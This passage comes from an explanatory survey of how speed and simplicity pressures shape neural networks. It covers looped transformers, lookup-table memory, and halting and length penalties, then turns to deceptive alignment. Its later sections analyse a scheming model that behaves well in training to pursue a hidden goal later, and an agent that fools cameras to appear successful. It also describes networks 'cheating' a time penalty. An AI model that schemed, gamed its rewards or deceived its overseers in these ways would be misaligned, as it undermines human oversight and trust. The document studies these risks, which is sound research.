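That is still a large improvement in recall for a model that gained no storage. Extra steps evidently help a network use what it has stored, so recall doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. The contrast also depends on which layers are looped. In another model with 12 distinct layers and 24 steps, Saunshi and colleagues looped only the middle four layers. It scored 11.0 on factual recall, almost as high as the 24-layer model, and 28.3 on math. When all 12 layers ran twice, the scores were 9.3 on recall and 34.3 on math.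 Better reasoning with weaker recall is therefore common among these designs, but looping doesn't always produce it.

A further experiment kept both the number of layers and the number of steps at 24, but added a training penalty that pushed each block of four layers to have nearly the same parameters as the next. A strong version of the penalty improved all the types of task, with factual recall rising from 11.2 to 12.5, math from 29.3 to 36.4 and basic reasoning from 47.5 to 57.2. A weaker version instead lowered basic reasoning to 42.5. Layers that are nearly copies of one another should take fewer bits to describe, so this is a rough test of more pressure towards simplicity with no change in running time.

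### A lookup table inside a language model

An ordinary transformer has no separate place to look things up, so it uses computation even for familiar phrases. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from earlier research in which a model needed about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales". After three layers, its internal state still represented Wales as a country.

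Cheng, Tian and their colleagues, at Peking University and the AI company DeepSeek, added an actual lookup table, which they call Engram, to a language model. Engram computes a storage location from the last two or three tokens and retrieves the list of numbers stored there. A gate then compares the list with the model's current state and reduces the list's influence if it doesn't fit the context. A lookup takes the same time however large the table is.

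The researchers then asked how to divide a fixed number of parameters between the table and the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. They held total and active parameters constant and divided only the inactive ones, which take up storage but no computation on a given token. At both model sizes they tried, the model did best when the table got 20–25% of these parameters. It did worse with no table, and also when the table took most of the parameters, which left too few experts for reasoning that depends on context.

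They applied this to a model with 26.7 billion parameters, replacing 17 of its 72 routed experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The modified model used the same training data and computation per token as the original. Its score rose from 57.4% to 60.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 48.8% to 50.7% on a test of trivia recall. The gains in reasoning were at least as large. Its score rose from 50.9% to 55.9% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 28.3% to 30.7% on a test of competition math.

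Cheng and colleagues argue that the table improves reasoning because the model no longer has to use some of its layers to recognize phrases. When they compared internal states, the fifth layer of the model with the table was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without it. The table saved several sequential steps, which the model could use for something else. Similar internal states are indirect evidence, but the higher reasoning scores support the same explanation.

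They also switched off the table in the finished model. The model kept only 29% of its score on the trivia test but 93% of its score on a reading test where the answer is in the supplied text. It had never trained without the table, so some of the drop in scores may come from the sudden change, but the difference between the tests suggests that the table held much of the factual knowledge while the rest of the network processed the supplied text.

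Engram also avoids most of the delay in reaching distant entries of a large table. An entry's location depends only on the input tokens, so the computer can start fetching it while earlier layers are still running. When a table of 100 billion parameters was stored in a computer's main memory and attached to a model with 8 billion, the model processed only 2.8% fewer tokens per second. Physical distance is therefore less of an obstacle to large tables when a program can determine early which entry it needs.

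### Storage that helps on new inputs

Unlike the tables for parity and primes, Engram's table uses short phrases as keys instead of whole inputs. Phrases from the training text often recur in text the model has never seen. With a fixed amount of storage, giving some of it to four-token phrases made the results slightly worse, probably because longer phrases recur less often. A key made of the entire preceding text would almost never match anything new.

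The phone book is an even clearer case, because a phone number has to be stored and can't be computed from a name. Jelassi and colleagues tested recall on names from the training data, so this is memorization by the definition used for the prime-number programs. Yet a model that answers questions about Wikipedia articles has to do much the same thing, even when the wording of a question is new.

Storing single examples can also be necessary for good accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 rare types of input, each with its own arbitrary answer and each making up one in 10,000 inputs. In a random training set of 10,000 examples, about 368 of these types appear exactly once. A learner that ignores one-off examples as probable noise will get new inputs of those types wrong, and they make up about 3.7% of all new inputs. A learner that stores the examples can answer correctly, as long as it recognizes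 new inputs of the same type. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman developed a general argument of this kind in 2020.

A learner can't distinguish a rare example from a mislabeled one using that example alone. Storing a mislabeled photograph does limited harm if it affects only the answers for very similar photographs. The networks at the double-descent peak did worse because fitting the wrong labels also disrupted their answers on other inputs. Whether storing an answer is useful therefore depends on how widely it applies.

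Nearest-neighbor language models show how a table can help with contexts it doesn't contain. For many positions in a text, they store the network's internal representation of the preceding words and the word that came next. Given a new text, the model finds the stored representations most similar to the current one and uses the words that followed them to adjust its prediction. This works for new contexts because the network has learned to represent similar contexts in similar ways.

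Such a table generalizes only because the network first computes a good key, which takes time. The fastest parity tree also gives each new string the answer of similar training strings, but it measures similarity using about ten bits of raw input. A strong penalty on time would likewise push a nearest-neighbor model towards a key that takes less time to compute.

### What a charge for time would change

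None of these experiments penalizes running time. In every model, the researchers fixed the number of layers or loops before training adjusted the parameters. The closest thing to a time penalty is a comparison between models with the same parameters but different numbers of steps.

In the four-layer language models, going from six loops to a single pass cut the number of steps from 24 to 4. Factual recall fell by 73%, from 6.7 to 1.8, while basic reasoning fell by 66% and math by 61%. If less time pushed a model towards stored answers, recall should have fallen least. Going from two passes through 12 layers to one came closer to that prediction, with recall falling by only 12% and basic reasoning by 30%. These percentages are rough because recall scores were so low to begin with. The results give no consistent sign that shortening the computation makes a language model rely more on memorization.

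Such a model could not have become a complete lookup table anyway. The 24-layer model's predictions left an average of about 2.9 bits of uncertainty per token. If the training text was about as hard to predict, storing what the model couldn't predict in 250 billion tokens would take about 720 billion bits, but a billion 32-bit parameters hold only 32 billion bits. The argument for the lookup table depends on a program being able to grow to any length, which a model with a fixed number of parameters can't do. Such a model could still memorize part of the data, or all of a much smaller dataset.

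A designer can relax this limit with little added running time, as Engram shows. With the rest of the model fixed, Cheng and colleagues increased the table from about 260,000 entries to 10 million, and the model's predictions kept improving without extra computation. Speed pressure that penalized each step heavily and storage only lightly would therefore give developers good reason to add larger tables. In these experiments, though, the tables worked alongside computation and made it more productive.

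How far developers would cut the computation depends on the form of the penalty. Saunshi and colleagues found that accuracy on each type of task rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, D, for models with 4 to 48 steps:

accuracy = α log D + β.

Suppose a developer subtracts a fixed penalty c for each of D steps. With natural logarithms, α log D − cD is largest when D = α/c, so doubling the penalty halves the best number of steps. Each halving lowers accuracy by the same amount, α log 2. If the penalty is instead c log D, the total changes in proportion to (α − c) log D. Extra steps then raise the total throughout the range if α is greater than c, and lower it if α is smaller.

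The formula describes an average over many questions, so it can't show what would happen if a network could use more steps on hard inputs than on easy ones. Storing common answers and computing rare ones, as gwern's chess program would, helps most when the penalty is on average running time. Transformers with a fixed number of steps save no time by doing this.

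## What happens when networks are penalized for taking more steps

Some networks learn when to stop computing instead of running a fixed number of layers or loops. Training them with a penalty on each step is the closest thing to a direct test of speed pressure.

### Paying for each step

*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a method for this, called ACT. It uses a recurrent network, which applies the same parameters at every step to update an internal state. After each step, an extra unit outputs a halting value between 0 and 1, and the network stops once these values add up to at least 0.99. The final answer is a weighted average of the steps' outputs. Each step's weight is its halting value, except that the last step's weight is whatever brings the total to 1. For instance, halting values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 stop the network after three steps,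 with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

Training minimizes

prediction error + τ(N + R),

where N is the number of steps, R is the weight left for the last step and τ is the penalty per step. Gradient descent can't reduce N directly because N changes in jumps, but it can reduce R by raising the earlier halting values. Eventually these add up to 0.99 one step sooner, and N falls by one.

This is a linear penalty, but it trades steps against errors instead of description length. On a yes-or-no question, a blind guess has an error of about 0.69 in the units Graves used. At τ = 0.1, seven extra steps add a penalty of 0.7, slightly more than that error. At τ = 1, the highest penalty he tried, a single extra step adds 1. A high penalty should therefore push a network towards guessing on hard inputs, just as guessing scored better than the parity rule once the penalty per step was high enough.

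Graves tested this on parity. Each input had 64 positions. Between 1 and 64 of them held a 1 or a −1, the rest held 0, and the network had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd. Networks without ACT took one step and were wrong almost 40% of the time. With ACT and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. When the penalty was too high, the networks took about the same number of steps on every input, and their errors rose sharply with the number of nonzero positions. At intermediate penalties, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the number of nonzero positions, generally more slowly when the penalty was higher.

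Graves suspects that a higher penalty leads a network to find the parity of a larger chunk of the input at each step and then combine the results. The network could even look up each chunk's parity in a small table, since 256 entries cover every combination of eight bits. In a second task, which chained up to ten logical operations, he suggests that a network may be able to learn about five operations as a single truth table and need a step-by-step method for more. He bases both guesses on step counts and error rates. If they are right, speed pressure made the networks store small reusable pieces rather than whole answers.

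The networks solved the addition task perfectly at every penalty Graves tried. Those with higher penalties learned from fewer examples, and the most efficient ones took about one step per digit, as one would expect from ordinary long addition.

### Outputs that grow to escape the penalty

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* assumed that gradient descent couldn't adjust a network's number of steps, and proposed gradually raising a fixed step budget instead. A reader pointed to ACT as a counterexample. The author replied that the later steps could scale up their outputs to make up for their low weights. The reader wondered how easy this would be when all the steps share the same parameters. The author thought that a network might count its steps, which would let it behave differently at later ones.

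Graves had already seen this in 2016, with a version of ACT that penalized the average stopping time instead of the total number of steps. He found that networks learned an ingenious way to "cheat", by running for many steps while keeping the average low. For example, if the first halting value is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1, and these are the probabilities of stopping at each step, the average stopping time is only 1.18 steps, but the network runs for ten. The first output has a weight of 0.98 and the tenth has a weight of 0.02, so the tenth has to be more than 49 times as large as the first to dominate the answer, and the networks learned to make it that large.

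His published formula removes the benefit, because N counts all ten steps regardless of their weights. So the objection is correct about one way of penalizing time, but it doesn't apply to every method with a halting probability.

### A speed prior over stopping times

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, proposed a different method. After step n, the network stops with probability λₙ, and its answer is the output of the step at which it stops. The probability of stopping at exactly step n is

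pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ₋₁).

During training, the method averages the errors of all the steps' outputs, weighted by the probabilities pₙ. If the network stops at the tenth step only 2% of the time, that step's error has a weight of only 2%, and scaling up the output doesn't change this.

The training loss also includes a term that measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a prior fixed in advance:

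average error + β × KL(p, prior).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The prior is geometric, with a weight of λ(1 − λ)^(n−1) for stopping at step n. It is a speed prior because each extra step multiplies the weight by 1 − λ. An extra step lowers the weight by 10% (about 0.15 bits) at λ = 0.1 and by 90% (about 3.3 bits) at λ = 0.9.

However, Banino and colleagues did not set out to minimize the number of steps. The KL term also penalizes a network for always stopping at the first step, because the prior gives some weight to every step. They argue that this encourages the network to explore different stopping times.

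The PonderNet paper used Graves's parity task and set β to 0.01. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and took fewer steps. With a prior that averaged ten steps, the networks ended up taking about three. PonderNet failed to solve the task only when the prior was set to λ = 0.9, which averages about one step.

The penalty for extra steps is too small to explain this failure. A network that always stopped at the third step would have a KL term of 6.8 bits, which β reduces to 0.07 bits, whereas guessing gives a loss of one bit per example. A three-step solution would therefore have had a much lower loss than guessing, but gradient descent evidently failed to find one. One possible reason is that this prior gives the third and later steps a combined weight of only 1%, which leaves training little opportunity to make them useful.

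Banino and colleagues also trained the networks on inputs with up to 48 elements and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and increased its steps to about five, while ACT did no better than chance. A network trained with a step penalty can therefore learn a rule that works on harder inputs, though this depends on the form of the penalty.

Researchers still disagree about whether to use a speed prior. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) describes one with a limit of eight loops, in which the weight falls by a quarter with each additional loop and the average is about three loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) instead gives every number of loops the same weight, so that the decision to stop depends on the difficulty of the input and not on a general preference for less computation.

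### Running the same loop for longer

Loop inlining saves time by replacing a loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. The opposite approach keeps the loop and runs it longer on harder problems. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* with networks that apply one block of layers repeatedly. They trained the networks on easy problems with a fixed number of passes, then allowed extra passes on harder ones.

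One task, prefix sums, was to find the parity of a string's first bit, first two bits, first three and so on. Looped networks trained on 32-bit strings solved only 25–35% of 40-bit strings with the same number of passes as in training, but more than 90% with extra passes. Ordinary networks of similar depth, which have separate parameters in each layer, solved less than 25% and could not be run for extra passes. In one plotted example, a looped network settled the early bits first and then moved down the string, much as a simple program for the task would.

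Running these networks for too many passes could ruin a correct answer. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) made two changes to prevent this. They gave the block a fresh copy of the problem on every pass, and they trained the network to continue from a partial solution after a random number of passes, which discourages it from counting them. The 2022 post discussed the same kind of counter, and a network that relies on one may fail when it runs for longer than it did in training.

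With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings for at most 30 passes solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 passes. Networks with neither change solved none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Bansal and colleagues then penalized running time by weighting errors more heavily on later passes. Accuracy on 512-bit strings fell to 72%. On mazes, the penalized networks got more than 99% of the training examples right and solved 93.8% of the 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes.

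The penalized networks had learned a method, since a table of 9×9 mazes would be useless on a 33×33 maze, but the method stopped working somewhere between the two larger sizes. It is more like an inlined loop than a lookup table, because it works only up to some limit. The experiment is the most direct evidence here that speed pressure can make a network generalize less well, though the researchers describe it as preliminary and it covers only one form of penalty.

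Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits and tested them on 20 to 60 digits. Training with more loops extended the range of lengths the networks could handle on average, but also made results vary more from run to run. Some networks still worked on much longer numbers, while others with similar accuracy on short ones failed soon after 20 digits.

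The table gives average accuracy on the longer numbers. A problem counts as solved if the network gives the right answer after any number of loops, up to two more than the number of digits.

| Training method | Accuracy on longer numbers | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 loops | 34.2% | 7.4 points |
| PonderNet-style stopping | 29.4% | 15.1 points |
| Learned stopping with no time penalty | 45.0% | 2.7 points |

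PonderNet's near-perfect result on long parity inputs therefore doesn't carry over to this task. But the two learned methods differ in more than the time penalty. The one without a penalty trains on a single randomly chosen stopping point per example, while the PonderNet-style method averages the errors from all stopping points, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible.

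### Fewer steps do not create more storage

A recurrent network uses the same parameters at every step, so cutting the number of steps from ten to one gives it no extra room to store a table. Graves considered giving each step its own parameters, but decided against it because doing so would blur the difference between adding parameters and adding steps.

His parity networks were far too small to store their training data as a lookup table at any time penalty, so their failures at high penalties must have taken some other form. They had 128 hidden units and about 25,000 parameters, which hold 800,000 bits at 32 bits each. Training continuously generated examples, about two billion in total, most of them different. Even at one bit per answer, a network could have stored less than 0.1% of them.

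*RecurTrace* (2026) added the penalties from ACT and PonderNet to a looped model that had already been trained, and kept its main parameters frozen. This is an extreme case, because the frozen parameters couldn't store anything new and the penalty could only remove computation. Few inputs benefited from extra loops, and the model stopped after a single loop at all six penalty settings. The paper cautions that this result isn't evidence against using either method to train a whole network from the start.

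The prefix-sum networks are a different case because their dataset is small. It contains 10,000 strings of 32 bits, so the answers take 320,000 bits in total. The repeated block in Bansal and colleagues' network has about 1.9 million parameters, or 61 million bits, which is enough to store every training answer nearly 200 times. Even with a time penalty, most of the networks' answers on much longer strings were correct, so having enough space for a lookup table evidently doesn't mean that training will produce one.

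### Penalties on written reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token they write takes another pass through the network, so the length of the reasoning measures running time. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and many now also penalize length to save computation.

*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest version of a length penalty. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct answer of l tokens gets 1 − γl, where γ is a small constant. According to the paper, simply adding a length penalty to the reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

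Many methods therefore relax the penalty on hard problems. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the penalty on correct answers when the model rarely solves a problem. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes another that adjusts the penalty during training according to the model's accuracy. These methods discourage a model from stopping early on hard problems, but they don't directly test whether it has learned to recall answers.

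*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model can still reach the correct answer with 90% less reasoning. The reduction was much greater for a model with 7 billion parameters than for one with 1.5 billion. Most of the original reasoning may have been unnecessary, or the larger model may have already learned more of the answers or methods. Benchmark accuracy isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, particularly if the benchmark is public and its problems may have appeared in the model's earlier training data.

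The incentive to memorize is stronger here than in the parity experiments. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and a model can solve a problem reliably in 5,000 tokens, which earns a reward of 0.5. A 500-token answer earns 0.95 when correct, so its average reward is higher if it is correct more than 53% of the time. If the problem comes up repeatedly in training, the model could memorize the answer and earn almost the full reward with hardly any reasoning.

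Storage wouldn't prevent this. At 100 bits each, 10,000 problems take a million bits, while 7 billion parameters at 16 bits hold 112 billion.

### Telling memorization from too little computation

A penalized network that does badly on new problems may have memorized its training answers, or it may have stopped computing too soon. Graves's experiments can't distinguish these explanations because the networks received new examples throughout training. The preliminary test by Bansal and colleagues suggests that the network learned a rule that works only over a limited range, but the test doesn't compare penalties of different strengths. Benchmark scores for reasoning models don't settle the question either.

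A better experiment would use a task with a known rule, such as prefix sums, and a fixed training set small enough for the network to memorize. To see what the step penalty does, researchers would train networks with a range of penalties and compare their accuracy on the training examples, on new examples of the same size and on larger examples.

| Effect of the penalty | Training examples | New examples of the same size | Larger examples |
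|---|---|---|---|
| The rule survives | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| The rule works only up to some size | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Stored answers replace the rule | Correct | Close to chance | Close to chance |
| The network stops too soon | Often wrong | Wrong about as often | Wrong more often |

The important measurement is whether the gap in accuracy between training examples and new examples of the same size widens as the penalty rises, since some gap may exist even without a penalty. Changing the number of parameters would be another check, because a network that relies on memorization should do better on its training set when it has more parameters but improve little on new examples. Researchers could also force the network to take extra steps after training. If its accuracy on new examples recovered, it still contained the rule and had only been stopping too early.

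The same design would work for reasoning models, but it is harder to be sure that a problem is new to them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) shows one way to ensure this, though without a length penalty. It tests models on questions that chain together several facts, using relations that never appear in the multi-fact training questions, so a model can't have memorized the chains. It also tests longer chains, which are rare in the training data. Researchers could add length penalties of several strengths to such a test and score both the training questions and the new ones. This would show whether the models had started to recall answers instead of working them out.

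## Storing a goal or working it out

A learned optimizer needs a way to tell good actions from bad ones. It can store a goal close to the one its developers intended. It can also store a much simpler goal and work out, on each input, that doing what training rewards best serves that goal. This second case is called deceptive alignment. As in the parity task, storing takes more bits and working things out takes more steps. But here the developers would want the optimizer to store the goal, whereas storing the answers was the failure in the parity task.

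*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an April 2022 post, compares the description length and running time of the two designs. It concludes that a suitable mixture of speed and simplicity would favor the stored goal. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* credits the post to an anonymous author.

### What each design costs

Both designs contain knowledge of the world and a procedure that searches for good actions. The first, which the post calls the fast honest design, stores a stand-in for the intended goal and searches for actions that score well on the stand-in. The stand-in fits the training data but may differ from the intended goal elsewhere. "Honest" means only that the model isn't hiding a different goal.

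The simple deceptive design stores the shortest goal available, along with instructions for planning in the outside world as well as in the current task. On every input, it has to work out that it can serve its goal later only if it does well in training now, and then work out what training rewards, before it can search for an action. This design is shorter than the honest one if the stand-in takes more bits than the simple goal and the planning instructions together, but it is slower because of the extra reasoning. According to the post, a third design, which stores both goals and a test for whether training is over, is longer and slower than the honest one.

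With an exchange rate of c bits per step, the total for each design is its length plus c times its running time. The honest design has the lower total when

c > extra bits in the honest design / extra steps in the deceptive design.

The condition follows from the post's list of what each design must spend time on, though the post doesn't write it this way. The post's inequality points in the opposite direction, apparently by mistake, since it would mean that taking longer to work out its goal helps the deceptive design.

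Suppose, using invented numbers, that the honest design is a million bits long and takes 10,000 steps on an average input. Its stand-in takes up 10,000 of those bits, while the deceptive design's goal and planning instructions take up 100. The deceptive design is therefore 9,900 bits shorter, but it takes 1,000 more steps to reason. The two designs score equally if one step counts as much as 9.9 bits (9,900/1,000). If a step counts for more than that, the honest design scores better.

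This calculation uses average running time. *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* explains why a penalty on maximum running time would be weaker. If the hardest inputs need 15,000 steps, a program can spend 1,000 steps on deceptive planning during a 10,000-step task without raising its maximum. A penalty on the average counts those steps on every input.

### A floor and a ceiling

The exchange rate can also be too high to favor the honest design. Suppose a lookup table of a billion bits could replace the honest design on the training data and find each answer in about 30 steps. It would add 999 million bits and save about 10,000 steps, so it would have the lower total at rates above about 100,000 bits per step. The post doesn't calculate this limit, but the method is the same as for the parity table. The honest design has the lowest total at rates between about 10 and 100,000 bits per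 step.

| Exchange rate | Honest design | Deceptive design | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per step | 1.010 million bits | 1.001 million bits | 1,000 million bits |
| 1,000 bits per step | 11 million bits | 12 million bits | 1,000 million bits |
| 1 million bits per step | 10,001 million bits | 11,001 million bits | 1,030 million bits |

As with parity, more training data makes the table longer, which raises the upper limit. If new kinds of examples require a longer stand-in, the lower limit rises too.

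There may be no suitable rate. Suppose the deceptive design needs only ten extra steps instead of 1,000, and the dataset is small enough for a table of ten million bits. The floor is then 990 bits per step, and the ceiling is about 900. As the rate rises, the deceptive design has the lowest total until the table replaces it. Speed pressure can therefore favor the intended goal only if the floor is below the ceiling, and nobody has measured either for a real learned optimizer.

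### A logarithm hardly affects the choice

Levin complexity adds one bit for each doubling of running time. In the example, the deceptive design's extra 1,000 steps increase its running time by 10%, which adds 0.14 bits to its total, while its simpler goal removes 9,900 bits. The deceptive design would have to run about 2^9,900 times as long as the honest design to have a higher Levin complexity.

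Saving one step reduces a logarithmic penalty by at most one bit, and by only about 0.00014 bits in a program that takes 10,000 steps. The floor in the example is 9.9 bits per step.

The prior of Filan and colleagues has a better prediction guarantee than Schmidhuber's, but it uses the same logarithmic penalty and would favor the deceptive design almost as strongly as a pure simplicity prior would. A linear penalty can favor the stored goal, but the proof that limits prediction errors under a logarithmic penalty gives no useful limit under a linear one.

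### Between search and a table

The programs considered so far store either all of their answers or none of them. In practice, a program could store many smaller items that save time. Storing an item lowers the total if its length divided by the average number of steps it saves is less than the exchange rate. The stand-in goal is one such item, and its ratio is 9.9 bits per step.

Rules of thumb can take far fewer bits to store for each step they save. Suppose an agent in a maze looks ten moves ahead and has three options at each move. It has to consider 59,049 sequences of moves. A stored rule that always eliminates one of the three options reduces this to 1,024. If each sequence takes ten steps to check, a 10,000-bit rule saves about 580,000 steps, which is about 0.02 bits per step saved. A speed penalty would favor this rule even at exchange rates hundreds of times lower than the rate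 needed to favor the stored goal in the earlier example.

The post describes search as a way of trading description length for time, with a lookup table as the alternative. In a reply to a comment, its author points out that reasoning abstractly about how to play Go works much worse than using good learned rules of thumb. Those rules are a step towards a lookup table, but the author considers that acceptable because a player with limited time would find much worse moves without them.

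Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on deceptive alignment, argues that having to adapt to many environments favors explicit reasoning about how to reach a goal, while having to act quickly in a limited range of environments favors local rules. For example, a bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, but the same instincts might fail in the cryptocurrency market.

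As a program stores more of these rules, it becomes harder to say what its goal is. In a maze agent that relies entirely on search, the goal is a separate part of the program. Changing it from "reach a door" to "reach something blue" redirects all of the agent's planning. If the agent also has stored rules for finding doors, the same change leaves those rules in place, and they may lead it away from blue objects. A complete table contains only a turn to make at each junction. It has no goal to change, hidden or otherwise, but it also can't be used to plan a route through a new maze.

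Very strong speed pressure can therefore prevent deceptive alignment by leaving no optimizer to be deceptive. Carlsmith suggests that rules of thumb may also make deception less likely under much weaker pressure. He calls a model a "schemer" if it does well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer's good behavior has to depend on a calculation that behaving well is still useful. If fixed rules produce all of that behavior, the calculation has no influence on it.

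Carlsmith's extreme example is AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It adapts to many situations within the game, but it would need to be much more goal-directed before a long-term plan for power could explain its play. More capable systems may also need less explicit reasoning for their tasks than they would need for scheming. Carlsmith makes this argument cautiously. People rely on habits and impulses for much of what they do, and many of them still seek power, so a mixture of rules and reasoning doesn't guarantee safety.

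### When the goal is not a separate part

Calculating the floor assumes that the two designs share a search procedure, so that its length cancels out. One commenter on the post called this assumption contentious, arguing that nobody knows how to train general problem-solving abilities with the goals "factored out". If an optimizer's rules for reaching a goal make up much of its search, changing the goal also changes the search. The difference in length between two optimizers is then more than the difference between their goals.

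The author replied that the argument gets stronger if a goal is a large collection of rules, because it takes up much more space. This is partly right. A deceptive model has to do well in training, so it needs either rules for the training task or enough time to manage without them. If it stores the same rules as an honest model, it loses most of its advantage in length. Without them it is much slower, and in the maze example it would have to consider about 58 times as many sequences of moves.

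Both possibilities help the honest design, but they make the floor hard to calculate because the extra bits and steps depend on which rules each model has learned. No single measurement of a goal would be enough. The author thought the argument didn't require a goal that could be separated from the rest of the program, only that any optimizer need some minimum amount of machinery, but the commenter was not convinced.

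The author did accept one consequence of the objection. A model with no separable goal can't easily switch from pursuing the training goal directly to pursuing another one deceptively, because it has no rules for pursuing the new goal. Carlsmith similarly argues that if a model's habits and patterns of attention all serve tasks that end within a short training episode, training would have to change much more than one stored goal to turn it into a schemer. Moving it to a slightly different short-term goal should be easier.

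A model's values might also affect how well it performs. Carlsmith imagines two equally able workers on a factory farm. One is an animal-rights advocate who wants money to donate to animal charities, and the other enjoys the work. The advocate will probably do the job less well, because compassion and horror interfere. A deceptive model would have a similar disadvantage, which counting bits or steps doesn't directly measure. But Carlsmith considers the argument speculative and gives it little weight, since many people work very effectively just for the money.

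### Why storing might be cheaper

The post argues that storing a fact carries a smaller total penalty than working it out, for most reasonable weightings of program length against computation. The main reason it gives is that a program that works out a fact by search has to consider several candidates and discard most of them. A better search can consider fewer candidates, but it takes more bits to describe. For example, a game-playing program that searches through sequences of moves may have to examine a huge number to find a good one. Adding a network that suggests promising moves greatly reduces that number, but the network's parameters have to be learned in training and stored in the program.

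Chess programs provide some evidence about the size of this tradeoff. Programmers have steadily improved the rules of thumb in these programs, so newer versions play better on the same computer. According to the post, an older program needs an exponential increase in computing power to make up for a few years of such improvements.

This suggests that a small amount of stored knowledge about chess can replace a large amount of computation. It is weaker evidence about goals, since all these programs have the same goal and differ in how well they pursue it. Working out that good behavior in training is useful may take far less computation than finding a strong chess move. The post doesn't measure either amount of computation, and its author calls the conclusion a vague intuition.

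One commenter doubted that the intended goal would be worth storing, because if it is complicated, the space might be better used for something like a table of the chemical elements. The commenter also expected a competent optimizer to work out what training rewards with almost no extra computation, because it has to understand its task anyway. The first objection raises the number of bits in the formula and the second lowers the number of steps, so each would raise the floor.

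The author replied that an honest model can take the same shortcut. A customer-service chatbot whose goal is to do whatever people seem to want observes that customers want politeness, and so it is polite. A chatbot whose goal is to make paperclips has to make the same observation, but first it has to work out that it can't make many paperclips now, might be able to later, and should therefore do what its overseers want. The commenter eventually agreed that the deceptive model had to be either slower or more complex than an honest one.

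This answer replaces a stored description of what people want with a short instruction to find out, which could make the floor much lower. If the instruction is only 50 bits longer than the simplest goal, and the reasoning about paperclips takes 100 steps, the floor is 0.5 bits per step. A logarithmic penalty is still below that. In a 10,000-step program, 100 extra steps add about 0.014 bits, much less than the 50 bits the simpler goal saves.

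It is also unclear whether the instruction is longer. The commenter pointed out that "I want X" is shorter than "I want to figure out what the environment wants", at least in English. The author instead compared a deceptive model, which has to represent X and also figure out what the environment wants, with an honest one, which only has to do the second. These comparisons depend on the language the programs are written in, and on whether a model already contains the necessary instructions for some other purpose.

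### A fast stand-in can still be wrong

Even if training selects the honest design, its goal may not be the intended one. In the mazes where every door is red, an agent that aims to reach something red isn't deceptive and doesn't need to reason about training. If color takes less computation to recognize than shape, a speed penalty would favor this goal over the intended one.

A commenter gave a more worrying example. Suppose developers train an agent to protect diamonds, and the agent learns that they judge its success through cameras. It might then fool the cameras whenever it can. The commenter could not see how to write down a speed prior that would rule this out.

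The author agreed that the argument doesn't apply to this agent, because the agent has no hidden objective. It fools the cameras because it directly pursues what training rewarded, a convincing view of the diamonds. This would still deceive the people watching, so the favorable result for honest designs covers only some kinds of deception.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* calls the problem of wrong stand-ins "still very worrying". It proposes looking for training data on which the simplest successful stand-in also gives the right behavior in new situations. For the mazes, this could be as easy as adding blue doors and red objects that are not doors, but it is much harder to know which examples are missing for a goal such as accepting human correction.

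The post's comparison also leaves out the order in which a model learns. An optimizer might acquire a bad goal early, before it knows it is in training, and start to protect it once it understands its situation. The post calls this route "path dependence" and doesn't claim to rule it out. A preference for the honest design would matter only if training could still move the model between the two designs.

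### How much a simpler goal saves

The figure of 9,900 bits in the example is invented, and there are reasons to expect a smaller one. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), a talk by Hubinger, divides a model's length into its knowledge of the world, its search procedure and its goal, and treats the goal as the part that differs between designs. In a comment on the talk, Robert Kirk objected that a deceptive model also needs a full description of the training goal, because it has to do well on that goal. An honest model could refer to the same description, so its own goal might be no longer than the deceptive model's.

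Carlsmith tries to estimate the difference. He assumes that a language model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, which allows at most a million parameters per concept. A schemer with a one-parameter goal would then save at most 999,999 parameters, about a millionth of the model's total, by leaving honesty out of its goal.

Carlsmith thinks even this estimate is too high, for the same reason as Kirk. If training rewards honesty, a schemer has to understand it too, so the estimate should count only the extra parameters needed to use an existing concept as a goal. The goal can be pictured as a pointer, a short code for the place where the model stores the concept. If the model has 2^50 concepts, each can have its own 50-bit code. At one parameter per bit, a typical goal needs at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest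 one, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. Carlsmith warns that he hasn't worked out the details, and that real networks may not have anything like pointers or a separate place for a goal.

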